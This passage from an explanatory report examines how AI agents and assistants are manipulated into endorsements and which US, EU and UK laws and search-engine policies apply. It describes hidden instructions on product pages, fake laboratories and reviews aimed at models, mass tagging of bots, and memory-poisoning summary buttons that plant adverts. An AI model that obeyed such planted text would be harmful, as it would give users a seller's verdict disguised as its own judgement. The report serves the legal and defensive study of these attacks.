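But Ayrey had said in July 2024, three months before GOAT existed, that he approved the bot's posts, and the token still reached $300 million. Some buyers may not have known this. Others perhaps didn't mind a human gatekeeper as long as the model wrote the words, which would also explain why the price recovered after Ayrey said that language models make typing errors. If so, a reviewer who only rejects drafts reduces the account's appeal less than one who rewrites them or picks favourites. This evidence comes from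 one token over a few days, though, and GOAT's price is a poor measure of what followers in general want.

Some developers have done the opposite. In *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the AI company Nous Research describes transferring an X account from its human developer to an AI that posts every 30 minutes, and calls the usual arrangement a "puppet show". This protects followers from an operator who secretly steers the agent towards tokens the operator owns. But once the developer gives up access, nobody can block or correct a bad post. A compromise would be to build into the sealed system a published rule that neither the developer nor an outsider could remove, such as never posting a wallet address.

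### Honest questions about products

A rule against discussing anything for sale would make many agents useless. A hiker who asks Fern which water filter to carry deserves an answer, and Fern can't give one without naming products. Makers of good new products would also lose a way to reach customers. Nobody has measured how many honest answers such rules would suppress on a live account.

An operator can reduce the loss by holding only the riskier answers. Suppose, for illustration, that Fern gets 1,000 product questions a month, and 900 of its draft answers mention only products on the operator's checked list. Fern can post those at once. A reviewer reads the other 100, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Such a list would work better for water filters, which change slowly, than for memecoins, because new ones can appear within minutes. The list also favors established brands,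 so the operator would need a way for newcomers to submit their evidence.

The rules can also vary with the size of the audience. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data got 44 impressions, whereas a post to Fern's main feed could reach 200,000 followers. Fern could reasonably name three filters in a reply to one hiker but need a person's approval before naming any of them to everybody. A promoter could still spread a screenshot of the reply, so Fern should at least give its sources there and say what it couldn't check.

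## Laws and platform rules on endorsements obtained by manipulation

As of December 2026, no regulator or prosecutor is publicly known to have acted against anyone for manipulating an AI agent into an endorsement. Most of the relevant laws predate these agents but still cover much of what outsiders do. The outsider who induced the endorsement usually faces the greatest legal risk. The operator who published it is at risk mainly if they knew or should have known that it was misleading, and the platform that carried it is rarely liable.

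### When praise counts as the seller's advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the ban applies to endorsements. The Guides aren't binding law, but the agency can act under section 5 against sellers who depart from them.

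The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser. A dog owner who buys a new dog food and praises it online has not given an endorsement in this sense, because nothing connects her to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer features her review on its homepage, the review becomes an endorsement. If a seller talks Fern into recommending a water filter and then advertises with a screenshot of the answer, the answer probably becomes an endorsement too.

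Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution", so it is unclear whether an AI agent qualifies. In the closest example in the Guides, a manufacturer sends free food to the owner of a dog with a large social media following and asks for posts, which count as endorsements. The FTC would presumably treat an agent's operator like the dog's owner, so an operator who accepts free tokens along with a request to promote them should disclose the gift. A disclosure on the agent's profile page wouldn't be enough, because the FTC considers it too easy for people reading a post to miss.

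Another example suggests who would be liable for planted evidence. A drug company pays a dermatologist to post that its acne treatment is "clinically proven". If the study she received has flaws that a doctor should have noticed, both she and the company are liable. If the study looked sound but the company withheld a better one that found no benefit, only the company is liable for the claim. By analogy, a seller who forges a laboratory report would be liable for Fern's recommendation, and Fern's operator probably wouldn't. The operator would be more likely to be liable if the post stayed up after someone reported the forgery. Advertising agencies and reputation-management firms can also be liable for deceptive endorsements they help create, and the same could apply to GEO agencies.

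### Does a hidden instruction deceive anyone?

The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a seller hides an instruction from shoppers on a product page, and an AI assistant obeys it by calling the seller's filter the best on the market, the shopper will think the assistant compared several filters. Most shoppers would want to know that the seller supplied the verdict.

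Advertisers are already liable for misleading statements made through others, so the seller would have a weak defence in saying that it addressed only a piece of software and that another company's assistant wrote the answer. The seller would do better to argue that the instruction was unlikely to work. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled, but hidden orders on web pages rarely work on current models, which makes "likely to mislead" harder to establish. The seller would also have a better case if everything the assistant repeated was true, since only the seller's influence would be concealed.

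A seller who uses a hidden instruction to get an assistant to make false claims about a product is probably engaging in a deceptive practice. No known court or FTC decision has tested this.

### Fake laboratories are an easier case

The FTC also has a binding rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in effect since 21 October 2024. It covers planted evidence, such as the filter seller's fake laboratory, review and forum thread, much better than it covers hidden instructions.

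The laboratory breaks the rule's ban on a business passing off an entity it controls as a source of independent opinions on products like its own. FTC staff give the example of a company that creates a fake seal of approval and awards it to its own products. The rule also bans reviews by invented customers. The forum posts may not qualify as "consumer reviews", which must appear on a site at least partly dedicated to reviews, but they could be false testimonials. In each case the seller breaks the rule by creating or spreading the false material, whether the intended reader was a person or a model.

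The rule mostly doesn't cover the assistant's own recommendation. According to FTC staff, the ban on company-controlled entities is the only part that applies to endorsements by organisations, and a seller doesn't control ChatGPT just by manipulating its answers. The rule doesn't require a shop that merely hosts customers' reviews to investigate whether they are genuine. Private parties can't sue under the rule, but a rival who loses sales could try the Lanham Act, the federal statute that lets competitors sue over false advertising.

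Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). The filter seller in the earlier example gained $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. If that seller had posted 100 fake reviews and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million. A 0.9% chance each year of paying that maximum would make the expected penalty equal to the seller's yearly gain. However, courts can impose far less, and the penalties apply only to knowing violations.

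### The nearest rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive contains a general ban on misleading consumers and a list of practices that are always unfair. Since May 2022, the list has included submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, or paying someone else to submit them. A seller who coaxes an endorsement out of an AI assistant probably hasn't "submitted" it. But the directive also treats hiding a practice's commercial purpose as misleading when that purpose isn't clear from the context, which describes a planted recommendation well. The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help a company whose assistant recommended the wrong supplier.

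The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, requires anyone who publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The duty also covers information derived from reviews, such as star ratings. An assistant's summary of what buyers think of a product seems to fit that description, so the operator of a shopping assistant could be held responsible for fake reviews that the assistant only summarised. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

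### Why US securities law gives memecoin buyers little protection

Section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933 prohibits publicising a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the payment and its amount. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million after the SEC accused her of promoting a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing that she had received $250,000 for it.

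The rule doesn't fit the typical manipulated agent, because an ordinary trader is not an issuer, underwriter or dealer, and somebody who tricks a bot pays nothing for the post. Most memecoins probably aren't securities either. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* compares typical memecoins to collectibles and concludes that federal securities law doesn't protect their buyers or holders. The statement is dated 27 February 2025 (Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues, 2025, *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*).

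Under the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, an investment contract is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Memecoin buyers instead rely on speculation and the mood of the market. According to a footnote in the SEC statement, a promoter's efforts are unlikely to meet the test if they amount to little more than hyping the coin on social media and getting it listed for trading. Getting a famous bot to praise a memecoin therefore probably doesn't make the coin a security. The statement has no legal force, and it doesn't cover investments disguised as memecoins.

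In March 2026 the SEC itself issued an interpretation, joined by the CFTC, the derivatives regulator. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Application of Federal Securities Laws* (2026) describes it as superseding earlier statements. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Clarifies Application of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026) reports that the interpretation classes "digital collectibles" as non-securities, so memecoins probably still aren't securities. The Howey test still applies, and a token that isn't a security can become part of an investment contract, for example through its issuer's promises.

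### What fraud law still covers

The SEC staff statement says other federal and state agencies can prosecute fraud in memecoin sales. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money by deception over the internet, whether or not they involve a security. The Commodity Exchange Act bans fraud and manipulation in commodity sales, and the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) confirms that some non-security tokens could be commodities.

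The CFTC can pursue fraud in these markets, but it doesn't supervise ordinary token trading the way it supervises derivatives. The Clarity Act would have given it a larger role. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026), the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026. When the staff statement appeared, Cieplak and colleagues described oversight of memecoins as an open question, and the Senate vote did not settle it.

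The closest US precedent is the 2021 case against the software entrepreneur John McAfee. Prosecutors accused him and his associates of making more than $2 million by pumping and dumping obscure tokens, which he praised on Twitter without disclosing his stake. He died before trial. McAfee allegedly wrote the misleading endorsements himself, whereas a trader who manipulates a bot gets it to write them.

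### The EU rule on praising what you hold

The market-abuse rules in MiCA, the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, have applied since 30 December 2024 and cover tokens that aren't securities. One banned form of manipulation is taking a position in a crypto-asset, "voicing an opinion" about it in traditional or electronic media without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time, and then profiting from the effect on its price.

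This rule describes McAfee's alleged conduct exactly, but it fits the manipulation of agents less well, because the trader holds the token while the agent posts the endorsement from the operator's account. An operator who owns the token and publishes the agent's praise comes closer to breaking the rule. Truth Terminal's creator held some GOAT but said he hadn't traded it, so profit would be hard to prove.

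Two other MiCA provisions fit the trader's conduct better. One bans behaviour that affects a token's price through "any other form of deception or contrivance". The other bans spreading information about a token that the person knew, or ought to have known, was false or misleading. A careless operator could break the second without intending to deceive. The market-abuse rules cover conduct outside the EU, but only for tokens admitted to trading on a regulated platform or for which someone has requested admission. They therefore probably don't cover a memecoin that trades only in an automated pool in its first hours, when an agent's post matters most.

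### Search engines now treat manipulation of AI answers as spam

Google's definition of search spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added this clarification on 15 May 2026, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* shows that the previous definition mentioned only deceiving users or manipulating systems into ranking content highly. Sites that break the policy may rank lower in the results or not appear at all.

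Several of Google's more specific rules cover methods described in earlier sections. Google treats white text on a white background as spam if its only purpose is to manipulate search engines. It also treats large numbers of unoriginal pages as spam if they are written mainly to influence rankings. On the day of the clarification, Google also published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features. Google has to distinguish optimisation from spam by what a page looks like, and a well-written page of false claims shows few signs of being spam.

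Bing acted earlier, telling site owners in July 2024 not to add content that attempts prompt injection against "language models used by Bing", with demotion or delisting as the penalty, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that a February 2026 rewrite expanded this into a full section on "Prompt Injection and AI Manipulation" that also covers Copilot. The section on keyword stuffing now includes text engineered to trigger citations or AI responses. The new guidelines also accept GEO by name as a way to make content eligible for use in AI answers.

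Each company's rules protect only its own products. Google's policy doesn't apply to instructions aimed at ChatGPT, and neither search engine can punish someone who tags Grok on X. X has a general ban on artificially amplifying content, which would cover the mass tagging of Truth Terminal, and it has suspended accounts that used Grok to repeat links. An outsider can open another account after a suspension, so that penalty is minor compared with removal from Google, which could ruin an established company.

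### A trader who coaxes a bot

Suppose a trader buys a memecoin, falsely tells a popular bot that the token funds a children's hospital, and sells after the bot repeats the claim to its followers. In the US this is probably wire fraud. Federal law treats someone who deliberately causes another to commit a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves, so it shouldn't matter that the bot wrote the post. A bot operator who didn't know about the scheme has not committed fraud.

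The case is much weaker if the trader tells no lies and just floods the bot with a word, as somebody did with "Russell". US fraud law generally requires a false statement or a misleading half-truth, and an ordinary trader has no general duty to disclose their holdings. A prosecutor could argue that the flood of messages faked public interest in the word. MiCA's ban on contrivances might cover the flooding more easily, if the token is within its scope.

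The platform faces the least legal risk in either version. US law generally shields it from liability for what users post, but it is much less clear whether this protects a company whose own model wrote the post, as with Grok.

### A company that plants a "remember us" instruction

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a summary button that also plants a note in the assistant's memory, calling a cloud provider the best one for enterprise investments. Microsoft counted 31 companies planting notes like this. Such a company would probably be responsible under section 5 if its note later produced a misleading recommendation, because the user asked only for a summary, never agreed to store an advert, and sees what appears to be the assistant's own judgement. The company's best defence is that "best" is a vague boast that nobody takes literally, but this defence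 is weaker than it would be for an ordinary advert, because the user doesn't know that the boast comes from the company.

In the EU and the UK, the main problem would be that the company hides its commercial purpose. The rules on fake reviews don't fit, since the note doesn't claim to describe a customer's experience. If the button targets Copilot, Bing's guidelines appear to cover it as well. It would be hard to hold the assistant's operator responsible for one planted note. But an operator that knows about the technique and does nothing would find it increasingly difficult to say that it had no reason to suspect such notes.

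### The enforcement record

The FTC's recent action under its review rule concerns ordinary reviews. In a December 2025 warning letter, the FTC gave the example of a business that rewarded employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family. It also cited a 2017 case against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly independent review sites. Those sellers were trying to fool human shoppers, but a seller who builds a fake laboratory to fool AI agents is doing much the same thing, so the FTC could bring a similar case without any new law.

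Neither Google nor Bing is known to have published a count of sites penalised for manipulating AI answers. There may be penalties, private settlements and unfinished investigations that the public doesn't know about.

Proof is probably a bigger obstacle than gaps in the law. An investigator would have to connect a planted text to a particular answer, show that the answer misled someone, and identify who was behind the text. The first step is especially hard when the answer was private and the assistant would word it differently the next time. Cases involving "Summarize with AI" buttons look easier to prove, because the button's link contains the exact instruction and usually names the company that benefits.
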